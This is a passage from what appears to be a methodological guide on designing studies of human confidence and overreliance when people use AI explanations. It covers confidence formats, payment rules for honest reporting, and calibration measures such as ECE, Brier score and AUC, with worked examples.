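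Researchers can also report confidence separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, so that readers can estimate average confidence for an AI with a different accuracy. Suppose people are 85% confident in right answers and 75% confident in wrong ones. In a study with equal numbers of each, average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%, so people are overconfident by 30 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, average confidence would be 84%, and people would be underconfident by 6 points. This estimate assumes that confidence in each type of answer would stay the same if errors were rarer, which may not be true if people notice the errors.

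### What participants know about the AI

If researchers state the AI's accuracy, participants all start with the same figure and don't have to guess it from their experience with other systems. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), some participants learned before their final guess that the AI had found the real person in one of five sets, and that this meant 20% accuracy. Giving both the count and the percentage makes the figure harder to misread.

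Telling participants how accurate the AI is also has a drawback. Someone who hears that the AI is right 70% of the time may write 70% as her confidence in every answer, and researchers then can't tell from her replies whether the explanations helped her distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

People also form their own views of an AI from its answers. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), researchers told some participants the truth about an AI's accuracy and misled others. People agreed more with an AI that was right 90% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, even when they were told that the better one was right only 60% of the time. Those told the true figure of 90% still answered only 65% of the items correctly, because they often ignored the AI. A researcher therefore can't assume that people believe the stated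 accuracy, and should give both groups the same figure. That figure should be the AI's accuracy on the items in the study, which can be far below its score on a standard test if the researcher has chosen many items that the AI gets wrong.

### Expertise and pay

An explanation can help people catch errors only if they are able and willing to check it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or checked only its surface. Results from students may therefore not hold for specialists. If a study includes both, researchers should test everyone's knowledge before they see the AI, then randomise the more and less expert participants separately. Asking people to rate their own knowledge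 is easier, but they may overestimate it.

Pay affects how much people care about being right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Bonuses came up in 52 of them, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the stakes had mixed results. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but another study found the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model.

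Participants in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* received £2 plus one penny per correct answer. Hardly anyone would spend an extra minute checking an explanation for a penny, although some may do it out of interest. People working in a hospital or a bank have much stronger reasons to check, so low pay probably makes explanations look less useful than they could be. Bonuses for correct answers also give people no reason to report their confidence honestly, so a study that measures confidence needs a different payment rule.

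### How many people

A power analysis calculates in advance how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reports that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies in explainable AI did not mention one.

Suppose people's average confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual significance level. Two separate groups would need about 140 people each. With only 20 people per group, the true difference would have to be about 13 points to give the same chance of detection. If each person completes both conditions, and people's average confidence in one correlates at 0.7 with their average in the other, about 42 people in total are enough to detect the 5-point difference.

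The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people who made 28 decisions each. A trial that splits 89 people into two groups could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points or more. Having each person make more decisions would help only a little, because someone who is unusually confident tends to be so on every decision. A small study can therefore find "no significant difference" between groups even when the true difference is large enough to matter.

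### A worked case: puzzles and law questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran one staged study and two studies with separate groups. In the staged study, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of figures with one panel missing and eight options to fill it. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained its answer in a few lines of text. In the other, it was DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap.

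| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 points but barely changed confidence. The explanation then raised confidence (p = 0.010) but not accuracy (p = 0.96). Without the middle stage, which showed the answer without the explanation, accuracy and confidence would have appeared to rise together, and the explanation would have looked harmless.

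The rise is only a fifth of a point, and like Hong and Roth's five-point scale, this scale can't show whether anyone was overconfident in absolute terms. No group took a third look without an explanation, so extra time could also explain some of the rise. Each block ended once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. This limited fatigue and guaranteed some disagreements to analyse, but students who often disagreed with the AI saw fewer puzzles.

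The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, which roughly combined 87.9% for DCNet on its test data and 62.5% for Claude on 16 puzzles. A student who therefore gave each of Claude's answers a 76% chance of being right would have been overconfident by over 13 percentage points because of the instructions. The figure was even less accurate for cases where students had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. The researchers analysed 206 of these cases, and their percentages imply that the AI was right in about 52%.

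Next, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither explanations nor displayed probabilities raised accuracy significantly above that of the group shown only the AI's answers. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in every group because the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group. The text explanations came with Claude's answers, the heatmaps and probabilities came with DCNet's, and the answer-only group saw five answers from each model. The groups did not all solve the same puzzles, and one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's, so differences between these groups may not come from the explanations alone.

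The last study found a large benefit from explanations. It gave ten logic questions from the law school admission test to 80 students, again in groups of 20. The AI, GPT-5, answered six of the ten correctly. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. Students shown explanations written by human experts got 55.5%, and those shown the AI's stated probabilities got 47.0%.

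Two changes account for the 24-point gain. Students who saw the AI's explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% in the answer-only group, which added 16 points. They also replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the correct one, compared with 27.5%, which added the other 8. The prompt asked the model to comment on all four options, which may be why students could find the right option when the AI picked a wrong one.

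Neither study measured confidence. If the students with explanations had become 24 points more confident on the law questions, their accuracy would have justified it. The law study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the answer alone helped. Students who saw only the answers would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had copied every one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual puzzles. That is plausible, but the model and the quality of its explanations also differed between the tasks, and the groups were small.

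### Whether people answer first

The students in Cohen and colleagues' staged study always answered before they saw the AI's answer. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering first changes the effect of an explanation. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately (a one-step workflow), and others decided first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer (a two-step workflow). About half the people in each workflow also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI on a five-point questionnaire.

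| Workflow | Mean trust, answer only | Mean trust, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two steps | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-step workflow, and lower in the one-step workflow. The differences were small, but the interaction was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Averaged over both workflows, trust was almost the same with and without explanations, so a researcher who tested only one workflow could have wrongly generalized from it. Trust also differs from confidence in a particular answer, and it was only weakly correlated (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI.

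People who answered first also followed the AI's wrong predictions more often, with or without explanations. By contrast, the 19 radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues agreed with the AI less after making a provisional diagnosis, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists were experts doing their usual work and rarely changed their provisional diagnosis. Spillner and colleagues' participants were mostly not specialists and earned a flat £3 regardless of performance. Either difference might explain the conflict.

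These results make it risky to generalise from a staged study to a product that shows its answer and explanation together. Cohen and colleagues saw confidence rise among people who had already answered twice, and Spillner and colleagues found that explanations were associated with higher trust only among people who had answered first. Researchers need separate groups that see the AI's output from the start to learn whether an explanation has the same effect when it appears with the answer.

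## Asking for confidence with probabilities, ranges and score estimates

Five-point ratings like those in the studies by Hong and Roth and by Cohen and colleagues can't show whether anyone was too confident. To measure overconfidence, a researcher has to ask for an answer, such as a probability, a range or a score, that can be compared with a true value.

### The main formats

| Format | Example question | What it can detect |
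|---|---|---|
| Probability, two options | "How likely is it that the answer you chose is correct, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain)?" | Overprecision |
| Probability, all other cases | "How likely is it that the AI's answer is correct, from 0% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right)?" | Overprecision |
| Range | "Give a low and a high figure so that you are 90% sure the true price lies between them." | Overprecision |
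| Full distribution | "How likely is the true price to fall in each of these bands? Your answers must add up to 100%." | Overprecision |
| Score estimate | "How many of the 20 problems did you answer correctly?" | Overestimation |
| Rating scale | "How confident are you in your answer, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely)?" | Changes in confidence; discrimination |

The 50% starting point works only for a person's own choice between two options, because someone who gives her choice less than a 50% chance should have picked the other one. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a scale that starts at 50% would make every guesser look 25 points overconfident. When the question is about the AI's answer, the scale has to start at 0%, because a person may be sure that the answer is wrong.

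*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used several of these questions in one study of people judging AI-generated videos. Participants stated their certainty after each judgment, estimated the share they had got right, and guessed how they ranked against others, which gives a measure of overplacement. On average, their certainty was 1.2 points too high and their estimated scores were 0.6 points too low, so the group looked almost perfectly calibrated. But both measures had a standard deviation of over 20 points across people, so the near-zero averages don't mean that each person was accurate about herself. Some of that spread is luck, since a person who judges a limited number of videos can score above or below her real ability.

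### What a rating scale leaves out

Suppose people rate their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average and get 78% of answers right. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, a rating of 4 means 75%, and they are 3 percentage points underconfident. If 4 means four fifths, or 80%, they are 2 points overconfident. If 1 means a guess between two options, or 50%, and 5 means 100%, then 4 means 87.5%, and they are 9.5 points overconfident. Participants aren't told which reading is right, and they may not all use the same one.

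A slider from "unsure" to "certain" has the same problem, even if the software stores its position as a number from 0 to 100. Someone who puts the marker at 80 doesn't necessarily think they have an 80% chance of being correct. Labelling the ends "0% chance of being correct" and "100% chance of being correct" solves this without any drawback.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.78 with no explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. This is good evidence that the explanations made little difference to average confidence. People also gave ratings of about 5.6 to 5.8 when the AI's advice was wrong, which seems high, but we can't tell from this scale whether they were overconfident across the whole set, or by how many percentage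 points.

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) asked American football fans to predict how many points a team would score. The fans then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that the prediction was within five points of the real score, and estimated the probability of this from 0% to 100%. The average estimate was 60.5%, but only 37.7% of predictions were that close, so the fans were overconfident by about 23 percentage points. Hu and Simmons point out that the 1-to-9 ratings can't be compared with accuracy in this way.

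### Ranges and the hit-rate test

When the answer is a number, such as a price or a date, people can give 90% ranges. If only 50% of these contain the true value, the ranges are overprecise by 40 percentage points. Ranges measure overprecision more directly than other formats because the width of a range shows how precisely someone thinks she knows the answer.

The test needs many ranges. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten 90% ranges, there is still about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the true value, so a researcher usually has to pool ranges from many people. The questions should also differ, because if everyone predicts the temperature on the same day, one cold spell can make nearly everyone miss.

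The hit rate can also be misleading on its own. Someone could reach 90% without thinking about the questions by giving nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one. Researchers can guard against this with the interval score, which for a 90% range is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value. Lower scores are better.

The interval score rewards a narrower range when the extra precision is justified. Suppose the true value is 100, and a person who has seen only an AI's estimate gives the range 70 to 130. The range contains the true value, so the score is its width, 60. She then reads a persuasive explanation of why the figure should be about 115, and narrows her range to 105 to 125. The width is now 20, but the range misses the true value by 5, which adds 100, for a score of 120. Her score has doubled, so her range got worse as she became surer. If the explanation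 had led her to 90 to 110 instead, her score would have dropped to 20.

The factor of 20 gives people a reason to report their uncertainty honestly. Raising the upper end of a range by one unit adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the true value lies beyond that end. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of the true value lying beyond it is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The same holds for lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side and covers 90%.

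The score has drawbacks. One typing error, such as 1,000 for 100, can outweigh hundreds of sensible answers, so researchers need to decide how to handle such errors before they see the data. Scores in dollars and years can't be averaged directly, but dividing each score by the answer-only group's average on that item puts them on a common scale. A poor score can also reflect ignorance rather than overprecision, because someone who knows little and honestly gives a wide range scores badly too. A study should therefore report the hit rate and average width along with the score. If an explanation halves the width of people's ranges but their midpoints stay just as far from the truth, it has made them more confident but no more accurate.

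Small changes to the question seem to matter little. Researchers can ask for the two ends of the range separately, first for a figure the person is 95% sure is below the truth, then for one she is 95% sure is above it. Soll and Klayman found that asking separately reduced overprecision modestly, but in a later experiment on temperatures it left the hit rate unchanged. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found that calibration was no different when people gave their best guess before the range than when they gave it after.

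### Spreading probability over every possible value

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed a different way to get a range, called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). A person sees every possible value divided into bands and states the probability that the true value lies in each. The probabilities must add up to 100%. The researcher then builds a 90% range by starting with the most likely band and adding its neighbours until the total reaches 90%.

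Hu and Simmons give an example of such a response. A person puts 8% on 41 to 50, 23% on 51 to 60, 48% on 61 to 70 and 21% on 71 to 80. The two most likely bands add up to 71%, so a 90% range must include another 19 percentage points, about nine tenths of the 21% in the top band. The range therefore runs from about 50 to 79.

Haran and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments.

| What people estimated | Hit rate, direct 90% range | Hit rate, 90% range from SPIES |
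|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

SPIES reduced measured overprecision in all three experiments, and almost removed it in the first. The midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the truth, so people hadn't become better at estimating. In the experiment on presidents, the ranges were twice as wide, at 36 years instead of 18. That experiment is the most convincing, because 334 people answered 16 questions each. In the Washington experiment, only 24 people gave direct ranges, and they all predicted temperatures in the same city at about the same time of year.

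The bands also influence the answers. When Haran and colleagues divided the temperatures into twenty bands instead of ten, people gave some probability to 6.4 bands on average instead of 4.2. Covering the same temperatures would have taken 8.4 bands, so their ranges became narrower. Groups in the same study should therefore see identical bands, and the bands shouldn't be centred on the AI's estimate unless the researcher wants to test the effect of that hint.

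### How much the format changes the result

How a study asks for confidence can change measured overprecision more than most AI explanations are likely to. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If people's errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges that narrow would contain the truth about 49% of the time.

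How overconfident people appear about the same range can depend on how the question is asked. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were very overconfident when they had to produce a range, but hardly overconfident when they judged how likely the same range was to contain the answer. A study of AI estimates could use the second kind of question, such as "How likely is it that the true price is within $10,000 of the AI's figure?"

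These results may mean that people have a fairly good sense of their uncertainty but can't turn it into a range. Juslin and colleagues later suggested how this could happen. Suppose someone remembers the prices of four similar houses and gives the lowest and highest as her 90% range. If the four are a random sample, a fifth house will fall between them only 60% of the time, so her range is 30 points overprecise. But if she is asked how likely the fifth house is to cost more than $300,000, she can use the same four prices and answer with the share that were above it. This estimate will be right on average.

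On this view, a hit rate of 50% reflects the difficulty of the task more than how sure people feel. Haran and colleagues think that, besides changing the form of the answer, SPIES may change how people think by making them consider values they would otherwise overlook. In the experiment on presidents, people who had already used SPIES gave wider ranges when they then answered the ordinary question (21 years on average, compared with 16 for those who started with the ordinary question).

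Hu and Simmons dispute this, arguing that people who see a row of bands may feel they ought to put some probability in most of them, even ones they consider impossible, which would widen the range without making anyone less sure. To avoid this problem, they asked everyone for a best guess and measured confidence in it the same way, whether or not the person had filled in a distribution. They expected filling in a distribution to lower confidence, but in the football experiment it raised the average stated probability by about 4 points compared with people who had only made a prediction. In an experiment about other people's preferences, the increase was 4 to 5 points, whether people made their guess before or after the distribution. There was no effect in a further experiment. In most of their studies, ranges were still wider with the distribution, as Haran and colleagues had found, so the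 same exercise made people look less overconfident when judged by their ranges and more overconfident when judged by their stated probabilities. Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate the effect of SPIES on later ranges.

The football experiment gives another reason to doubt that ranges measure confidence. People who gave higher ratings and probabilities were more willing to bet on their predictions, with a correlation of 0.28. If a narrow range meant that someone felt sure, people who gave narrow ranges should also have been more willing to bet, but the width of directly stated ranges was almost unrelated to betting (−0.05).

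But not all overprecision comes from having to produce a range. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people to spread probability over bands for quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker in a given city. Participants were still about 10 points overprecise on average. Some learned the median, the value that half the workers fall below. This helped them center their distributions correctly, and overprecision fell from about 11 points to 8. But their distributions were no narrower than those of participants who hadn't learned the median. Soll and colleagues conclude that people have a reasonable idea of how much commuting times vary, but don't widen their distributions to allow for their own ignorance of the city.

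The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix applied to the ranges afterwards will work consistently. Multiplying every width by 2.5, for example, might suit one set of questions but could easily be wrong for another.

The safest choice for a study of explanations is to use one format for every group and name it with the result. Other researchers can check the claim "Explanations raised overprecision by 12 points, measured with 90% ranges", but not "People are 40 points overconfident", which omits the format. The same people might be 10 points overconfident if asked for probabilities. If the effect of the explanation appears with both probabilities and ranges, it is much less likely to come from the way people handle ranges.

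### Paying for honest confidence

A bonus for correct answers doesn't depend on the confidence a person states, so someone who wants to look competent can exaggerate without losing money. Some payment rules pay people more for stating their confidence honestly, while others pay them less. The table shows the average payment in cents, out of a maximum of one dollar, for someone who believes her answer has a 70% chance of being right.

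| Confidence she states | Correct answers only | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Lottery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 50 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 70% | 70 | 58 | 79 | 74.5 |
| 90% | 70 | 66 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose a participant believes her answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The linear rule pays her a dollar minus the gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't). Under this rule, she earns most on average by claiming to be certain. The quadratic rule squares the gap before subtracting it, so large errors reduce the payment much more than small ones, and she earns most on average by stating 70%.

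Under the lottery rule, a computer draws a number from 0 to 100 at random. If the number is below the participant's stated confidence, she wins a dollar if her answer is correct. Otherwise, she wins it with a percentage chance equal to the number drawn. Suppose she thinks her answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If she says 90% and the computer draws 80, the prize depends on her answer, so she has a 70% chance of winning instead of the 80% she would have had by answering honestly. If she says 50% and the computer draws 60, she has a 60% chance instead of 70%.

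The lottery rule has an advantage over the quadratic rule when people dislike risk. Under the quadratic rule, they can make their payment more predictable by moving their reply towards 50%, which hides overconfidence. The lottery rule offers only one prize, and people have the best chance of winning it if they answer honestly. But the lottery rule takes longer to explain, and people who misunderstand it may give worse answers than people who get no bonus at all.

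Both rules give weak incentives, since exaggerating by 20 points costs her 4 cents under the quadratic rule and 2 cents under the lottery rule. The quadratic rule also has a loophole when people choose their own answers. On a four-option question, someone who knows that one option is wrong can pick it, say 0%, and collect the full dollar. Paying a separate dollar for each correct answer closes the loophole, because she then averages 149 cents by choosing her best answer and reporting her confidence honestly. The lottery rule doesn't need this addition, since picking a wrong answer and saying 0% gives her only a 50% chance of the prize.

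Participants don't have to see the formula. Soll and colleagues paid up to 20 cents per question under a version of the quadratic rule, but told people only that they would maximise their expected bonus by reporting their true beliefs, and that more accurate responses would earn more. This is easy to follow, but it works only if people believe it. A bet is simpler still. Hu and Simmons gave people 20 cents and let them bet it on their prediction, either doubling it or losing it. Someone who cares only about the average payment should accept if she thinks her chance of being right is above 50%, so accepting doesn't show whether her confidence is 55% or 95%.

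According to a comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, most studies that ask for ranges don't pay people in a way that rewards honest answers. The comment suggests that payment rules that do this may be hard to design for ranges. The interval score provides such a rule for ordinary 90% ranges, and a researcher could subtract it from a fixed bonus. The bonus has to be large enough that the payment rarely falls to zero, since a worse miss can't reduce it any further.

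Payment helps rule out the possibility that people only said they were sure, but no payment rule can correct a sincere mistake. A person who believes she is 90% likely to be right will say 90% under any rule that rewards honest answers, and will lose money if she is right only 60% of the time.

### When to ask, and about whose answer

People who work with an AI can be confident about several things, so a confidence question should name the answer it is about, as in "Your final answer is B. How likely is it that B is correct?" If the AI chose A, researchers can also ask how likely A is to be correct, then use the two replies to check whether the person understood the scale. If only one answer can be correct, the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so someone who gives A 80% and B 70% has not understood the scale.

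In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) study people's confidence in themselves and in the AI, both before and after they take its advice. Their confidence beforehand may affect whether they seek advice, and the advice may then change their confidence. Researchers who ask about confidence only at the end can't tell whether a confident user trusted the AI from the start or came to trust it because of what it wrote.

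If the screen shows the AI's confidence, people may shift their own towards it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) asked for people's confidence after their first decision and again after the final decision they made with the AI. The second rating was closer to the AI's confidence. When people's final decision agreed with the AI's, their average confidence was 3.3 points from the AI's, and when it didn't, the gap was 6.8 points. A study of explanations should therefore show the AI's confidence to every group or to none. Otherwise, a change that seems to come from the explanation may come from seeing the AI's confidence.

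Asking a person for a range makes it clearer whether the question is about her answer or the AI's, because her range for the true price reflects everything she believes about it, including how far she trusts the AI. To measure trust in the AI separately, a researcher can ask how likely the true price is to fall inside the AI's own range.

### Ranges from people who use computer forecasts

Few experiments ask people who have read an AI's explanation to give ranges, and the clearest examples are older studies of statistical forecasting systems. One reason may be that most AI studies use multiple-choice or yes/no questions, for which a range makes no sense.

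In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006), 116 business students saw graphs of 30 stock prices. Each graph came with a forecast for the next week, a 95% range and an explanation, and the students could change the forecast, the range or both. The explanations were short or long, and used confident words such as "definitely" or cautious ones such as "possibly". The students changed over half of the ranges. They changed the width by 14% on average when the explanation was long and confident, and by 16% to 17% in the other groups.

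A subgroup of 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was. Their final 95% ranges contained the real price 85% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 72% of the time when they found it misleading, so the ranges were overprecise by about 10 and 23 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show that good explanations prevented overprecision. The researchers had generated the prices artificially, so explanations that mentioned, for example, a new government subsidy gave no real information about them. Students who disliked an explanation also changed the range more often, and those changes may have caused the extra misses. Or they may have disliked the explanations for the prices that were hardest to predict. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made the ranges better or worse.

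*Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2013) compared forecasts with and without explanations. People trusted the system more when it explained its forecasts. Those who didn't trust it tended to narrow its ranges, which made the ranges less well calibrated. An explanation might therefore reduce overprecision by increasing people's trust, so that they leave a sound range unchanged. However, the link between distrust and narrower ranges is only a correlation, and the benefit depends on the system's original ranges being wide enough. These results are also weak evidence of how people would behave with a language model that gives a single figure and a fluent argument for it, because they would have no range to leave unchanged.

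## Scoring confidence against accuracy

Researchers can compare people's stated probabilities with outcomes in several ways, and different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. Stated ranges require the hit rate and the interval score instead.

In a hypothetical task, a person takes an AI's answer to each of 20 questions and states how likely each answer is to be correct. The AI gets 14 right. In Case A, she sees only the answers. In Case B, she also reads persuasive explanations, which raise her confidence in every answer by 15 percentage points. In Case C, she reads informative explanations, which raise her confidence in some answers and lower it in others.

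| Case | The ten answers she is less sure of | The ten answers she is surer of |
|---|---|---|
| A: answer only | 60% confident, 6 correct | 80% confident, 8 correct |
| B: persuasive explanation | 75% confident, 6 correct | 95% confident, 8 correct |
| C: informative explanation | 50% confident, 5 correct | 90% confident, 9 correct |

Her accuracy is 70% in every case, so the explanations changed only her confidence. They made it less useful in Case B and more useful in Case C.

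### Mean overconfidence and the calibration curve

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

mean overconfidence = average confidence − share correct

In Case A, her average confidence is 70% and she is right 70% of the time, so the difference is 0. In Case B, the difference is 85 − 70 = 15 points. In Case C, it is 0 again, so reporting only this figure would hide the benefit of the informative explanations.

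Opposite errors also cancel out in the average. Suppose someone is 40% confident in each of ten answers and 100% confident in each of ten others, and gets seven right in each set. His mean overconfidence is 0, although he is underconfident by 30 points on the first ten and overconfident by 30 points on the rest.

A calibration curve shows such errors. For each level of confidence, the researcher plots the share of answers that were correct. If confidence matches accuracy, the points lie on the diagonal, as they do in Cases A and C. In Case B, both points lie 15 percentage points below it. The man whose errors cancel has one point far above the diagonal and one far below.

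The curve can look more precise than it is. Six correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The curve also doesn't show how often people used each confidence level, so Steyvers and colleagues added a histogram to each of their curves. The histograms showed that much of the miscalibration came from people giving high confidence to many answers.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether faces were real or synthetic, then plotted accuracy against confidence ratings from 1 to 5. People were right more often when they gave higher ratings, but the plot's diagonal for perfect calibration has no clear meaning because the ratings were not probabilities.

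### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the curve into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the minus signs, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

In Case B, this is 10/20 × |0.75 − 0.60| + 10/20 × |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.15. It is 0 in Cases A and C, and 0.30 for the man whose errors cancel.

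Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, it can't show whether people were too sure or not sure enough. If the explanations in Case B had made the person 15 points less sure of every answer, her ECE would also have been 0.15. Researchers therefore need to report mean overconfidence alongside ECE.

ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin, ECE equals the absolute value of mean overconfidence, so the man's ECE falls from 0.30 to 0. Narrower bins reveal more errors, but each contains fewer answers, so chance creates larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 60% and ten at 80% won't get exactly six and eight right every time. Her ECE will average about 0.11 by chance alone, or about 0.04 with 200 answers split the same way.

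Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this problem by simulation. They repeatedly drew 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated image classifier and sorted them into 15 equal-width bins. ECE was consistently large, although the true error was zero. They also compared three methods of correcting confidence on each of ten real classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice of method as their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten.

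Steyvers and colleagues argue that bias in ECE matters less when a study only compares conditions. This holds if the bias is the same in each condition, but chance adds more to a small error than to a large one. If the true rates in the example are 60% and 80%, repeated samples of 20 answers give an average ECE of 0.11 in Case A and 0.17 in Case B, a difference of 0.06 instead of 0.15. Mean overconfidence doesn't have this bias, because chance raises it as much as it lowers it. The problem was much smaller for Steyvers and colleagues because they pooled everyone's answers, and one of their experiments had 41 people with 40 questions each.

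Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also recommend a version of ECE that estimates the error due to chance and subtracts it. Their own version uses as many bins as possible while accuracy keeps rising with confidence. It is reasonable to assume that accuracy rises with confidence for a trained classifier, but this may not hold for people if an explanation makes some wrong answers especially convincing. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many answers would justify only twice as many bins.

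### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. In Case A, the six correct answers at 60% each add 0.4² = 0.16, and the four incorrect ones each add 0.6² = 0.36. The eight correct answers at 80% each add 0.04, and the two incorrect ones each add 0.64. The total is 4.00, which divided by the 20 answers gives a score of 0.200. The same steps give 0.2225 in Case B and 0.170 in Case C, so the Brier score ranks the three cases correctly. It is also the basis of the quadratic payment rule, under which she would earn an average of 80 cents per answer in Case A, about 78 cents in Case B and 83 cents in Case C.

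The score doesn't show why one case is better than another. The meteorologist Allan Murphy solved this in 1973 by splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base uncertainty is the overall share correct times the share incorrect, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It is the score she would get by reporting 70% confidence in every answer. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share correct at that level. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share correct at each level and the overall share correct. Both averages weight each level by its share of the answers.

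- Case A: 0.21 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.200
- Case B: 0.21 + 0.0225 − 0.01 = 0.2225
- Case C: 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.170

The persuasive explanations added a calibration error of 0.15², or 0.0225, and left discrimination unchanged. The informative explanations quadrupled discrimination. In Case B, the person would have scored better by saying 70% every time, because her calibration error was larger than her discrimination. The parts add up exactly to the score only when each bin contains a single stated probability, rather than a mix such as 71% and 79%.

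*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an example that shows how misleading the total Brier score can be. A person gets 60% of her answers right. She reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every incorrect one. Her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors, so her discrimination is 0.24, the maximum at that accuracy. (Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would raise it further, but under their own formula this is impossible.) Yet her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.25 she would get by reporting 50% every time.

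Base uncertainty makes Brier scores hard to compare between groups that differ in accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' law study, the rise from 48.5% to 72.5% correct would by itself lower base uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.20, so the Brier score could improve even if people's confidence had become no better calibrated and no more discriminating.

### AUC and tied answers

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one:

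AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The example has 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In Case A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 32 pairs (eight correct answers at 80% and four incorrect ones at 60%), the two are tied in 40, and the incorrect answer has higher confidence in 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is (32 + 20) ÷ 84 = 0.62. Case B has the same AUC because adding 15 points to the confidence of every answer doesn't change their order. In Case C, AUC is (45 + 17) ÷ 84 = 0.74.

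| Measure | Case A | Case B | Case C |
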